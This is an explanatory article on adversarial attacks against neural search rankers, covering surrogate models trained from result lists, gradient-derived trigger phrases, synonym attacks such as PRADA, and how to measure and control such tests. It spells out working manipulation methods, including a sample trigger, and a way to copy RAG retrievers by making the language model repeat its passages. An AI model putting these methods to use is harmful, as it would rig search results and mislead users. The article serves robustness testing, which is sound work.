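# Adversarial attacks on neural passage ranking: surrogate rankers, gradient-derived triggers and the testing of search systems

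## Neural ranking and the attacks on it

Adversarial attacks on neural passage ranking are deliberate changes to a text that make a search system rank it higher or lower than its content warrants. These systems use a neural network to estimate how relevant each passage (a paragraph-length piece of a web page) is to the query, and they order results by that score. Adding a few words, or swapping one word for another, can change the score a lot. Since about 2020, researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, have published a series of such attacks, mostly on public models and public data. People have tried to manipulate search engines to get traffic since the early days of the web, so anyone who runs a search system needs to know how vulnerable its ranker is to manipulation.

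### One query through the pipeline

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) illustrate their attack in *Order-Disorder* with the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", presumably a misspelling of Pavlof, a volcano in Alaska. The collection to be searched holds 8.8 million passages, too many for a large neural network to score one by one while a user waits, so search systems work in two stages.

First-stage retrieval narrows the millions of passages to perhaps a thousand candidates, usually with BM25, a formula from the 1990s. BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score, each further repetition of a word adds less, and the score is corrected for passage length. BM25 matches words but does not account for their meaning. The thousand candidates for the volcano query included a passage about the French and Indian War, very likely because it mentions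 the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict".

The second stage reorders the candidates with a slower but better model. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, set the pattern that most later systems follow. BERT is a neural network that Google pre-trained on a large body of text. Nogueira and Cho joined the query and one passage into a single input of at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), so that every layer could relate any word of the passage to any word of the query. A final layer then computed the probability that the passage was relevant. The system repeated this for each of the 1,000 candidates and sorted them by probability. Such a model is called a cross-encoder. Nogueira and Cho's system scored 36.5 on the standard test queries, compared with 16.7 for BM25, on a measure explained below. For the volcano query, a cross-encoder called MiniLM-L-12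 correctly ranked the war passage low, in 998th place.

The cross-encoder reranks only the passages that BM25 retrieves. An attack on the reranker alone can therefore work only if BM25 already retrieves the target passage, the one whose rank the attacker wants to change.

A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and compares them. In their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the general relevance score as g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d)), where ψ extracts features from the query q, φ from the document d, and η from the two together. A dense retriever usually has no η. It loses some precision as a result, but an operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance, which makes the method fast enough for the first stage. Attacks on dense retrievers have their own literature, including the recent *SentAttack* (2026).

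In a language-model reranker, a large language model receives the query, often with several candidate passages in one prompt, and writes out a ranking. When candidates share a prompt, the input for ranking a passage includes its rivals, whereas a cross-encoder like Nogueira and Cho's gives a passage the same score regardless of what else is on the list.

### Pairs, losses and gradients

A ranker is trained to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is wrong and small when it is right. Nogueira and Cho trained on single passages, each labelled relevant or not relevant. Many rankers instead learn from pairs of passages for the same query, one better than the other. A common loss for pairs is the hinge loss, max(0, β − s₊ + s₋), where s₊ is the score of the better passage, s₋ is the score of the worse one, and β is a margin, often 1. With β = 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.4 give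 a loss of 0.4, and the loss is zero only when the gap is at least 1. Various ranking losses work well on top of BERT. Han, Wang and colleagues used them in *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020) and took first place on a public passage-reranking leaderboard in April 2020.

Pairs are useful for attacks because they require only an order, not relevance scores, and every search system shows outsiders an order. An attacker can collect result lists, treat each higher passage as the better of a pair, and train a surrogate ranker on them. The hinge loss can also serve as the attacker's objective. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats the target document as the better passage and each of its rivals in turn as the worse, then searches for the edit that lowers the total loss.

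Training and attacks both rely on the gradient, a list that gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes when that number rises slightly. Training repeatedly moves the model's parameters, its millions of internal numbers, in small steps against the gradient while the texts stay fixed. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the passage.

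Gradients are easy to use against images, because a picture is already a grid of numbers and an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Words can't be changed so gradually. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, its embedding, and the gradient applies to that vector. A small step along the gradient almost certainly leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any word. The attacker can then move to the nearest real word, but Wu and colleagues note that doing this for all words alike tends to produce word salad. The gradient also describes only the immediate surroundings of the current word's embedding, and the next real word may lie well outside them, so a swap that looks good according to the gradient can turn out useless.

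Exhaustive search is not feasible either, because BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and six free positions allow more than 10²⁶ sequences. Gradient methods for text work around this gap between continuous vectors and discrete words. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, for instance, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) first optimise "soft words", which are weighted mixtures of the whole vocabulary, and then search for real words close to the result.

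### The data, the models and the measures

Most of the published experiments use the MS MARCO collection. *MS MARCO* (2016) introduced it with 1,010,916 questions sampled from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing and 8,841,823 passages from 3.6 million web documents. About half a million queries are for training. The public development set has 6,980 more, most of which have only one passage marked relevant (*Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, 2022). In *MS MARCO* (2021), Craswell, Mitra and colleagues credit the collection's size with making progress in neural ranking possible, and report a large jump on its leaderboard in January 2019, when Nogueira and Cho submitted their model.

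The second test set is TREC Deep Learning 2019, from the yearly evaluation campaign of the US standards institute NIST. It uses the same passages with new queries. According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), the organisers handed out 200 queries, each with 1,000 BM25 candidates for participants who only wanted to rerank. NIST's assessors then judged many passages for 43 of the queries on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The best system built on a pre-trained language model beat the best traditional one by 37.4 per cent on the passage task.

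Two measures of ranking quality recur. MRR@10 scores each query as one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the first ten, and averages the scores over all queries. NDCG@10 adds up the relevance grades of the first ten passages, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order.

The two rankers that Liu, Kang and colleagues attacked are BERT-Large, the larger of the two standard sizes of BERT, and MiniLM-L-12, a compact twelve-layer model distilled from a bigger one. Both are cross-encoders that anyone can download already fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Liu, Kang and colleagues give these figures, in per cent:

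| Ranker | MRR@10, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, MS MARCO | MRR@10, TREC 2019 | NDCG@10, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 68.5 | 49.7 |
| BERT-Large | 37.1 | 43.3 | 85.5 | 72.6 |
| MiniLM-L-12 | 39.7 | 45.6 | 90.1 | 74.3 |

The smaller model is slightly better on all four measures. The large gap between the two MRR columns comes mostly from the labels. On MS MARCO, a good passage that no annotator marked counts as a miss, while the TREC assessors marked many passages per query, so scores on one set are of little use for predicting scores on the other.

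### What makes a passage adversarial

Wu and colleagues define an adversarial example for ranking as a changed document that ranks higher for the query than the original and whose similarity to the original, as measured by a separate language model, is at least a set threshold ε. Other work relaxes the similarity requirement. Song and colleagues insert text unrelated to the query, and Liu, Kang and colleagues add a trigger, a short sequence of tokens, before the unchanged passage.

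The first condition separates ranking from classification. A spam filter scores each message separately, and an attack succeeds when the message crosses a fixed threshold. A passage's rank depends instead on how its score compares with those of competing passages. If an edit raises a passage's score by half a point, the passage climbs forty places when forty competitors were less than half a point ahead, but none when the nearest was a full point ahead. The same edit can therefore change the ranking greatly for one query and not at all for another, even though it raises the score by the same amount both times.

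When many passages are ranked closely together, a move of one place means little. As a control, Raval and Verma (2020), in *One word at a time*, replaced one random word in a relevant passage with its nearest neighbour in meaning. On MS MARCO, this pushed between 50 and 67 per cent of the passages down by at least one place, depending on the ranker, but at most 1 per cent down by at least five. Any success rate that counts one-place moves needs a control of this kind.

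An attack can leave ordinary quality measures unchanged. The survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues defines a ranker as robust if its score on a measure such as MRR changes by no more than a small δ when adversarial documents enter the test collection. But if the relevant passage stays first and an advertisement rises from 998th place to second, the reciprocal rank for that query is still 1. Attack papers therefore also track the rank of each target passage.

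### From keyword spam to surrogate rankers

People manipulated search rankings long before neural rankers existed. Term spamming fills the body, title or meta tags of a page with words from the queries its owner wants it to rank for. Link spamming creates networks of links to make a page look important. Search engines developed detectors for both. The crudest form of term spamming, query insertion, copies the whole query into the passage, and researchers still use it as the baseline for more sophisticated attacks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues concede that such spam still works well against neural rankers, but they study subtler attacks because spam is easy to detect.

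Raval and Verma instead demoted relevant passages, attacking DRMM, Duet and KNRM, three neural rankers from before BERT. Their attack is black-box, since it needs only the ranker's scores, although the survey lists it under white-box methods, which have access to the model's parameters and gradients. An evolutionary algorithm improved a population of 500 candidate edits over 100 rounds. In lists of 50, changing one token per passage moved 87 per cent of relevant MS MARCO passages down at least five places under Duet and 89 per cent under KNRM, but only 11 per cent under DRMM. Some edits damaged the passage by removing a query word. This cannot be the main explanation for the Duet and KNRM results, because a variant that penalised changes to query words did nearly as well on both.

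Song and colleagues had full (white-box) access to Birch, a BERT-based document ranker. They took irrelevant newspaper articles ranked between 900 and 1,000 and inserted text computed to match the query, excluding the query's own words to rule out keyword stuffing. Almost half of the articles reached the top ten. When the inserted text also had to sound natural, 12 per cent did. However, Birch scores each sentence separately and adds up the results, so one planted sentence can raise the score of a whole article. When Liu, Kang and colleagues tried the same technique on a cross-encoder that takes the entire passage at once, again with full access, only 13 per cent of the passages reached the top 100. They suspect that Birch's sentence-by-sentence scoring explains the difference.

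Few outsiders have access to a search engine's parameters, and two 2022 papers describe attacks that don't need them. PRADA and the imitation attack of Liu, Kang and colleagues both train a surrogate using only ranked results, use its gradients to compute a change to a passage, and then try that change on the original ranker. PRADA replaces words with synonyms, while the imitation attack adds a trigger. In one example, adding "is known as torvolf" to the start of the passage about the French and Indian War moved it from 998th place to 65th in MiniLM-L-12's ranking. The nonsense word shares its ending with the misspelt volcano, but it doesn't make the passage any more relevant to eruptions. This is a single example selected for the paper, and 65th place is still far below what most users look at.

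## Choosing the attacker, the passages and the measures

To judge from the trigger that lifted the passage about the French and Indian War how vulnerable the ranker is, a tester also needs to know what information the attacker required, how many attempts they made, why they picked this passage and how far down the list users read. The tester should settle these conditions before running any attack, because choosing them afterwards can easily produce the combination that makes the ranker look safest or the attack look strongest.

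### What the attacker can see

Wu and colleagues divide black-box attackers, who lack the model's parameters, into two groups. A score-based attacker can only send queries, but sees the relevance score of each result. A decision-based attacker sees only the order of the results, which is all that most search engines show.

An attack is much harder without the ranker's scores, because a decision-based attacker can't tell an edit that narrows the gap to the next competitor from a useless one. PRADA is a decision-based attack that replaces words one at a time and keeps a replacement only if the passage's rank improves, so it discards small gains that might have added up.

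The owner of a ranker has its parameters and can run both white-box and rank-only tests. A white-box test estimates how much damage an attacker could do if the parameters leaked or a surrogate matched them closely, while a rank-only test estimates what an outsider could do today, so the results belong in separate columns. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, compare PRADA with their own attack, which adds or substitutes the single word whose embedding is closest to the average of the query's word embeddings. They gave PRADA white-box access to save computation, so their figures for PRADA are not comparable with those originally published for it.

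The tester also has to decide what else the attacker knows. Liu, Kang and colleagues allow that the attacker may have a small part of the ranker's training data. The length of the visible list matters too, since an attacker who sees only the first hundred results can't tell when a passage moves from 998th place to 700th. Wu and colleagues choose their targets from the top 100 partly because real search engines cut their lists short.

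### Counting the queries

An attack that uses a surrogate queries the target ranker at two stages, and published descriptions tend to emphasise only the first. Wu and colleagues collected the target's rankings for more than 5,000 queries on each dataset to train their surrogates. Their attack, PRADA, then requests a new ranking from the target after each proposed synonym, up to 50 times for a document and 20 times for a passage. With 200 test queries and nine texts attacked per query, that allows up to 90,000 further requests for documents and 36,000 for passages.

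In a laboratory, each request takes a fraction of a second of computing. An outsider would have to publish the edited page, wait for the search engine to index it again and repeat the search, perhaps 50 times for one document. Liu, Kang and colleagues avoid testing each edit on the target by first collecting rankings for the 6,980 MS MARCO development queries and then computing each trigger on the surrogate.

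The second stage is sometimes easy to miss. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) train a large language model to write sentences that raise a passage's rank, and they state that the trained model needs no further access to the target. But their published procedure inserts each candidate sentence at each possible position, scores every version with the ranking model and keeps the best. Each score requires a query to the target, which counts towards the query budget, unless the attacker uses another ranker for this step.

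More attempts also raise the success rate, even if the method is no better. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), a study of recommendation systems built on web-connected language models, allows 20 iterations per attack and records the best rank reached. If a random edit had a 10 per cent chance of reaching the top results, 20 independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A random control therefore needs as many attempts as the attack it is compared with.

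### The aim and the permitted edit

Most published attacks promote a passage. In the threat model of Bigdeli and colleagues, the attacker can change only their own document, before the search system indexes it. This fits a seller or a propagandist with a website. The kind of demotion Raval and Verma studied requires the attacker to edit the passage being demoted, which usually belongs to someone else.

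The attacker may want to raise a passage's rank for one query, for a topic or for nearly everything users type. Liu, Zhang and colleagues list two test collections that group queries by topic, one of them with 4,000 queries from MS MARCO. Broader attacks plant passages that a retriever returns for many unrelated queries. For both topic-wide and broader attacks, the tester should measure success on queries that the attacker didn't use to compute the edit, since a real attacker can't know how users will phrase their questions.

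The limit on how much an attacker may edit a text needs to be proportional to the text's length. Liu, Kang and colleagues add six words at the front of a passage. Wu and colleagues replace up to 20 words with synonyms, and Bigdeli and colleagues add a sentence of about 20 tokens that must neither contain the query nor answer it. Such a sentence lengthens the average MS MARCO passage, which has 58 words, by about a third. It would lengthen the average MS MARCO document, which has 1,129 words, by less than 2 per cent.

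A trigger's position in the passage also affects its success. When Liu, Kang and colleagues dropped their requirements for natural wording, triggers placed at the front moved 33 per cent of passages into the top 100, compared with 24 per cent for triggers placed at the end.

Testers must also choose whether to repeat first-stage retrieval after the edit. Karmakar and colleagues replace the original passage with the edited one and rerank the same list. This isolates the reranker, but in a complete system, replacing a query word with a synonym could lower the passage's BM25 score so far that it never reaches the reranker.

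### Which passages to attack

For each of 200 queries, Wu and colleagues draw one target passage at random from each of nine ranges of ranks, 11–20, 21–30 and so on up to 91–100. They leave out the first ten because those passages can't rise much. Liu, Kang and colleagues take the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 candidates. Bigdeli and colleagues use an Easy-5 set, with one passage from each block of ten between ranks 51 and 100, and a Hard-5 set, with the passages ranked 996 to 1,000.

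The same attack can produce very different results on these two sets. With their stronger model, Bigdeli and colleagues report an average gain of 59.7 places on Easy-5 and 940.5 on Hard-5, yet 44.5 per cent of the Easy-5 passages reached the top ten, compared with 22.2 per cent of the Hard-5 passages. A passage in 75th place can gain at most 74 places, so the difference in average gain mostly reflects where the passages started.

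Passages at the bottom of the list can hardly fall. The one in 1,000th place can only stay or rise, so even a meaningless change to its score will often count as a success. When Bigdeli and colleagues reran the trigger attack of Liu, Kang and colleagues on MS MARCO, it counted as successful on 80 per cent of Hard-5 passages, although only 0.4 per cent reached the top 50. On Easy-5, where passages have room to move both ways, the success rate was 47 per cent and passages fell three places on average. The triggers in this rerun were close to useless on both sets, so the 80 per cent success rate is misleading on its own.

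Between the extremes, success varies with rank. Karmakar and colleagues calculated success rates for each block of ten ranks and found that passages at roughly 40 to 80 were easiest to promote. They suggest that higher passages already have scores near the maximum, while lower ones are too far from the query for one word to help. Wu and colleagues also found lower rates at both ends of their range, with 84.5 per cent at ranks 11 to 20 and 87.5 per cent at 91 to 100, against 96.7 per cent over all their documents. Passages in the middle of the list may also be easier to promote because their scores are closer together.

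A passage's starting rank depends on the ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues chose their passages from the ranking of MiniLM-L-12 and later used the same passages against other models. On DistilRoBERTa, another cross-encoder, the average gain on Easy-5 was 113.5 places. A passage that starts in the top 100 can rise at most 99 places, so DistilRoBERTa must have ranked some of these passages below 100 before the attack. A tester who compares rankers can keep either the passages or the starting ranks the same, but usually not both.

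The choice of queries can matter just as much. Bigdeli and colleagues generated attacks for 1,000 MS MARCO queries. For 875, at least one attack met their threshold for a large gain, and they trained on 800 of those. The remaining 200 queries became the test set, which therefore contains all 125 on which no attack had met the threshold. These make up 62.5 per cent of the test set but only 12.5 per cent of the original sample. This may partly explain why their stronger model moved 44.5 per cent of Easy-5 passages into the top ten on MS MARCO but 79.5 per cent on TREC 2019, where they used all 200 queries.

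### Measuring the result

Suppose an attack moves five passages from ranks 996, 997, 998, 999 and 1,000 to ranks 900, 850, 700, 400 and 45. The gains are 96, 147, 298, 599 and 955 places, or 2,095 in total. In the table, r is a passage's rank before the attack and r′ is its rank afterwards.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | share of passages with r′ < r | 100% |
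| Rank boost | average of r − r′ | 419 places |
| Top-100 rate | share of passages with r′ ≤ 100 | 20% |
| Top-10 rate | share of passages with r′ ≤ 10 | 0% |
| Normalised rank shift | average of (r − r′) / r | 42% |

All five passages rose, but none reached the top ten results. One passage accounts for almost half of the total gain. If each had risen by 419 places, the success rate and the rank boost would be the same, but the top-100 rate would be zero.

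The attack success rate is the least informative of these measures because a move of one place counts as much as a move of 900. Karmakar and colleagues report up to 91 per cent success for their one-word attack, with an average gain of 13 places.

A top-k rate is closer to what users see, but it depends heavily on the threshold. On Easy-5, a passage in 51st place enters the top 50 by rising one place. If some targets start inside the top k, the tester should count them separately, as *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* does. Success@k counts every target that ends in the top k, while Promote@k counts only those of them that started outside it.

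Normalised rank shift gives more weight to moves near the top. A rise from 20th to 10th place scores 50 per cent, the same as a rise from 1,000th to 500th. For passages that all start near 1,000th place, it is almost exactly the rank boost divided by 1,000, so it adds no information in the worked example. Liu, Zhang and colleagues define it only for edited passages that first-stage retrieval still selects, so the tester has to report separately the ones that drop out.

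None of these measures accounts for which passages the target overtakes. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the mean help-defeat rate, which does. This is the share of a query's helpful documents that now rank below an adversarial document, averaged over all adversarial documents. It suits health search, for instance, where a harmful page does most damage when it displaces good advice.

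Other measures describe the size of the edit. The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the number of words in the text. Counting the added tokens is clearer for insertions, but that count is almost zero for a synonym attack, however many words it replaces. Bigdeli and colleagues therefore also report the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For PRADA on Easy-5, they report 0.1 inserted tokens and an edit distance of 13.1.

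Semantic similarity is usually the cosine between vectors that a separate language model computes for the original text (u) and the edited text (v):

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, whereas Bigdeli and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, so a similarity of 0.9 in one paper is not the same as 0.9 in the other. A high similarity also does not mean that readers will take the text for unaltered. When Wu and colleagues overwrote part of each document with repeated query words, the results still had an average similarity of 0.88 to the originals, but human annotators judged only 6 per cent of a sample to be unaltered.

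### Controls and what to report

A test needs three controls. In the unperturbed control, the tester runs the original, unedited passages through the whole procedure again. A cross-encoder should return the same order, and any movement comes from ties, numerical noise or a software mistake. A language-model reranker may return a different order each time, so the control then shows how much movement to expect without an attack.

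The random control uses the same number of tokens as the attack, at the same positions, but chooses them at random. Wu and colleagues ran a similar control, and the results varied widely. Replacing the first 50 words of each document with random words promoted 66 per cent of the documents, but replacing the last 50 promoted only 11 per cent. On passages, where they replaced 20 words, the figures were 9 per cent at the beginning and 21 per cent at the end. An attack with a success rate of 60 per cent could therefore do much better than random words on passages, but worse than random words at the beginning of documents.

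Query insertion shows whether a complicated attack achieves more than copying the query, and often it doesn't. In Liu, Kang and colleagues' tests on MiniLM-L-12, copying the query moved 68 per cent of passages into the top 20, while their triggers moved only 5 per cent but were harder to notice. Bigdeli and colleagues compare their method with six earlier attacks but not with query insertion, so their results don't show how much rank an attacker loses by avoiding the query's own words.

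Even with good controls, results can be hard to reproduce. Liu, Kang and colleagues report that on TREC 2019, with MiniLM-L-12 as the target, their triggers raised the five lowest of 1,000 passages by an average of 373 places. Bigdeli and colleagues used the published code and settings on the same ranker and got 110. A difference in the surrogate is a more likely cause of the gap than the choice of queries. The original test covered a random 100 of the 200 queries, but for all 200 to average 110, passages for the other 100 would have had to fall about 150 places each, which is impossible because they started in the bottom five.

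To let another team trace such a gap, a test report should include:

- the exact version of the ranker and any surrogate, the first-stage method and the number of candidates
- the attacker's access, and the number of queries sent to the target for training the surrogate, finding edits and choosing the best version
- the identifiers of all queries and target passages, and the rule for selecting them
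- the limit on the edit, its position and the number of attempts per passage
- the rank of every passage before and after the attack and under each control, including passages that fell or dropped out of the candidates

Anyone with the individual ranks can compute whichever measure they prefer and estimate its uncertainty properly. Five passages attacked for the same query compete with many of the same passages, so 1,000 attacks on 200 queries provide less information than 1,000 independent trials. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling the queries rather than the passages.

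## Training a surrogate from the target's rankings

Liu, Kang and colleagues train their surrogate on the target's result lists alone, as do Wu and colleagues, but the two groups turn those lists into training data in different ways.

### From a result list to 400 pairs

Liu, Kang and colleagues send the target a query and take the top 25 passages from the ranked list it returns, plus four others from the list at random. Pairing the top 25 with each other gives 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, and pairing each of them with each of the four gives 100 more. That makes 400 pairs per query, or about 2.8 million for the 6,980 MS MARCO development queries (the paper reports about 2.7 million). They label a pair positive when the higher-ranked passage comes first, then add the same pair in reverse order with a negative label, so that both labels are equally common.

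The surrogate is a BERT-Base model with one linear layer on top, which they call Pairwise BERT. For each pair they run it twice, once on the query and the first passage and once on the query and the second. Each run produces two numbers, which form the vector s, and the loss is

L = −y · log softmax(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where softmax turns the two differences into probabilities and y picks out the correct label. This simplifies if u stands for a passage's second number minus its first. When passage i outranks passage j,

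L = log(1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The loss is 0.69 when the two passages have the same u, 0.44 when i's u is 0.6 higher, and 1.04 when i's u is 0.6 lower. Reversing a pair and flipping its label gives the same loss, so the reversed pairs add no information about the target.

Liu, Kang and colleagues found that the surrogate ranked passages better when trained on about 400 pairs from each query's list than on about 1,000. The smaller sample gave the higher MRR@10 on MS MARCO in all twelve comparisons, which covered four mixtures of top and other passages and three kinds of starting model. The researchers suspect that the larger sample contains too many easy pairs, in which a good passage is paired with an obviously bad one.

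### Why the order is enough

The loss uses only the fact that i outranks j. If the operator doubled every score, the result lists would stay the same, and so would the pairs and the surrogate. The attacker therefore can't recover the target's scores, but promoting a passage only requires overtaking its competitors, so the surrogate's scores can be on a different scale. Ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, usually needs the larger model's scores, and Liu, Kang and colleagues point out that an outsider therefore can't use its standard losses.

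Rankings don't show the attacker the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 9.1, 9.0 and 2.3 produce the same list as 9.1, 5.0 and 4.9, although in the first case the second passage almost came first. The 400 pairs also contain less information than their number suggests, because the 24 comparisons between neighbours in the top 25 and the four between the 25th passage and those outside the top 25 imply the remaining 372. *Caliber* (2026), a study of defences for models behind paid interfaces, describes training on full scores as far more sample-efficient than training on labels alone. An attacker with only ranks should therefore expect to need more queries.

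Rankings have also been enough to train surrogates outside text search. *LLM4MEA* (2025) describes an attack that copies recommendation systems from lists of their top k items, without probabilities. One term in its loss preserves the order within the list, and another penalises the surrogate for scoring items outside the list higher than items in it.

### PRADA's simpler labels

Wu and colleagues borrow from pseudo-relevance feedback, a search technique that assumes the top results of a first search are relevant. They send the target a collection of queries, record its top 100 documents for each, and label the first document relevant and the other 99 irrelevant. Their surrogate starts as BERT with no earlier training in ranking. They train it with the hinge loss on pairs of documents, each pairing the first document with one of the other 99, so that it learns to score the first document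 higher. They label only one document relevant per query because most MS MARCO queries have only one.

This discards the order of everything below first place. The surrogate learns what distinguishes the top document from the rest, but nothing directly about why one document ranks 40th and another 60th, although the documents PRADA attacks all start between 11th and 100th place. It may still learn enough, since the qualities that put a document first probably also help lower down. Wu and colleagues don't report how closely their surrogate's rankings match the target's. Their attack's success rate doesn't measure this either, because PRADA checks every word replacement on the target itself and discards the ones that fail.

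### Measuring agreement

Liu, Kang and colleagues use two measures to compare a surrogate's ranking with the target's. Top-10 overlap is the share of the target's first ten passages that also appear in the surrogate's first ten, in any order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) calculates the overlap at every depth and gives the most weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the overlap between the two rankings' first places, A₂ the overlap between their top twos, and so on. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Liu, Kang and colleagues set p to 0.7 and calculate the measure to depth 1,000, but the first ten depths then carry 97 per cent of the weight, so the lower 990 places hardly affect the measure.

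Suppose the surrogate swaps the target's first two passages and ranks the rest in the same order. Top-10 overlap is still 100 per cent, but RBO falls to 70 per cent. If it swaps the ninth and tenth instead, RBO is 99.8 per cent.

The comparison uses the 43 TREC 2019 queries that NIST's assessors judged, and the surrogates were not trained on any of them. Ten places per query gives only 430 places to compare, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is about one passage.

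The best surrogate for MiniLM reached a top-10 overlap of 77.2 per cent. Liu, Kang and colleagues first trained it as a ranker on a small part of MS MARCO's training data and then on MiniLM's rankings. Because an outsider may not have the target's training data, they also tried starting with Natural Questions, a public set of questions from Google's search logs with passages from Wikipedia. That surrogate reached 77.0 per cent. Without any earlier training in ranking, the figure was between 71 and 73 per cent. This range includes two conflicting figures in the paper for what appears to be the same surrogate, 72.8 per cent in one table and 70.9 per cent in another.

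Prior training may matter less than this suggests. With 1,000 pairs per query instead of 400, the surrogates without it reached 74.1 to 75.8 per cent and still trailed those with it by only a few passages in 430.

In their introduction, Liu, Kang and colleagues support their claim of close imitation with an MRR@10 of 89.9, compared with MiniLM's 90.1, and a top-10 overlap of 77.2 per cent. These figures come from different surrogates. The one trained first on Natural Questions scored 89.9 with an overlap of 77.0 per cent, and the one with an overlap of 77.2 per cent scored 88.4. The mix-up makes little numerical difference, but a surrogate can score about as well as the target without ranking passages as similarly, and pairing the figures obscures this. A third surrogate, without prior training, also scored 89.9 but had an overlap of only 73.0 per cent.

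*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Jagielski and colleagues (2020) with distinguishing these two properties of a copied model as accuracy, which means matching the original on natural inputs, and fidelity, which means matching it even on adversarial ones. An attacker needs fidelity because the surrogate has to predict how the target will score an edited passage. Both overlap measures use unedited passages near the top of the list, but Liu, Kang and colleagues attack passages from the bottom. A tester can address this by editing some low-ranked passages at random and counting how often the surrogate and the target agree on which version is better.

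### How much of the agreement comes from imitation

The 77 per cent top-10 overlap should be compared with the overlap between the target and a ranker that was not trained on the target's results. Competent rankers produce similar results anyway, because they are all built to find relevant passages. Comparing the 77 per cent with the roughly 1 per cent expected from two random orderings of the same 1,000 candidates would therefore exaggerate how closely the surrogate copies the target.

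Liu, Kang and colleagues report an overlap of 75.3 per cent for such a ranker, a Pairwise BERT trained only on MS MARCO's public labels. When explaining their measures, they say they compared the model with BERT-Large, but when discussing the results, they say the figure is the overlap between two Pairwise BERTs trained identically except for their random starting values.

If the comparison was with BERT-Large, imitation made the match worse, because the three surrogates trained on BERT-Large's rankings reached only 66.1 to 72.1 per cent. If it was between two versions of Pairwise BERT, MiniLM's 77 per cent is about as high as the match between two versions of the same ranker. That would be a good result for the surrogate, but it would also mean that two models can share three-quarters of their top ten without either having learned from the other. On both readings, most of the 77 per cent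 can be explained without imitation.

A better test is whether a surrogate resembles its own target more than it resembles another ranker. The table gives Liu, Kang and colleagues' results as percentages. Both surrogates in the first four rows started with Natural Questions.

| Ranker | Compared with | Top-10 overlap | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate of MiniLM | MiniLM | 77.0 | 66.1 |
| Surrogate of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 68.4 | 58.2 |
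| Surrogate of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| Surrogate of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Pairwise BERT trained on public labels | BERT-Large or its own twin | 75.3 | 64.4 |
| Surrogate of that Pairwise BERT | that Pairwise BERT | 77.7 | 84.7 |

Training the surrogate on MiniLM's rankings instead of BERT-Large's raised its agreement with MiniLM by 8.6 points, or about 37 of the 430 places. The corresponding gain for BERT-Large was 2.7 points. The surrogates therefore learned something specific to their targets, but it accounts for a small part of the total agreement.

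In the last row, where the target was itself a Pairwise BERT, the surrogate was a close copy. Top-10 overlap was barely higher than in the row before, but RBO rose from 64.4 to 84.7 per cent, which means that the surrogate reproduced the order at the very top much better. MiniLM's surrogate is a loose imitation by comparison, with an RBO of 66.1 per cent, close to that of the ranker trained only on public labels.

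Shared public data probably explains much of the similarity. MiniLM and BERT-Large both learned from MS MARCO, and so did the surrogate with the 77.2 per cent overlap. The surrogate that started with Natural Questions had no MS MARCO labels, but it learned from MiniLM's rankings of MS MARCO passages, which reflect those labels. The experiments therefore can't show how well an outsider could copy a ranker trained on private data, such as a shop's purchase records. Liu, Kang and colleagues also don't report the overlap between MiniLM and a ranker trained on the public labels alone. That control would show most directly how much the 6,980 queries added to the overlap. A tester who owns the target can run it by training one more model.

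Agreement was lower in *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study that copied a different kind of target, the dense retrievers inside retrieval-augmented generation systems. In these systems, a language model answers questions from retrieved passages, and users never see the ranked list. The researchers got the language model to repeat the passages it had received and used those as positive examples. They took negatives from lower positions and from the rest of the collection. Including some negatives that the untrained surrogate itself ranked highly also helped, presumably because these expose its disagreements with the target.

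For four retrievers, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the surrogates' top-10 overlap with the targets was between 56.7 and 62.6 per cent. Their NDCG@10 was within 2.3 points of the targets', so again the quality was similar but the rankings were not. Chen and colleagues started with a public BERT ranker already trained on MS MARCO, and they give no overlap figures for it before imitation. Their evidence that imitation helped is that the attacks worked better after it.

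### Earlier and later work on copying models

Copying a model through its outputs is called model extraction or model stealing. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) first formalised the problem and extracted simple models such as decision trees with a moderate number of queries. Papernot and colleagues (2017) then trained substitutes for image classifiers and used them to compute adversarial images that also fooled the originals. The ranking attacks follow the same approach.

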